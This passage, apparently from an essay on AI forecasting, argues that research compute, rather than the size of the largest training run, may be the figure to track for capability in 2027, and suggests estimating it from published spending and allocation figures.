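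The dispute matters for 2027 because a company can run more copies of an AI researcher, but each experiment still needs chips. If Tadepalli is right, compute remains a useful guide to capability, but the figure to forecast is research compute rather than the size of the largest training run. Outsiders could roughly estimate research compute by combining You's estimates of total compute spending with the allocation figures that Anthropic has begun to publish.
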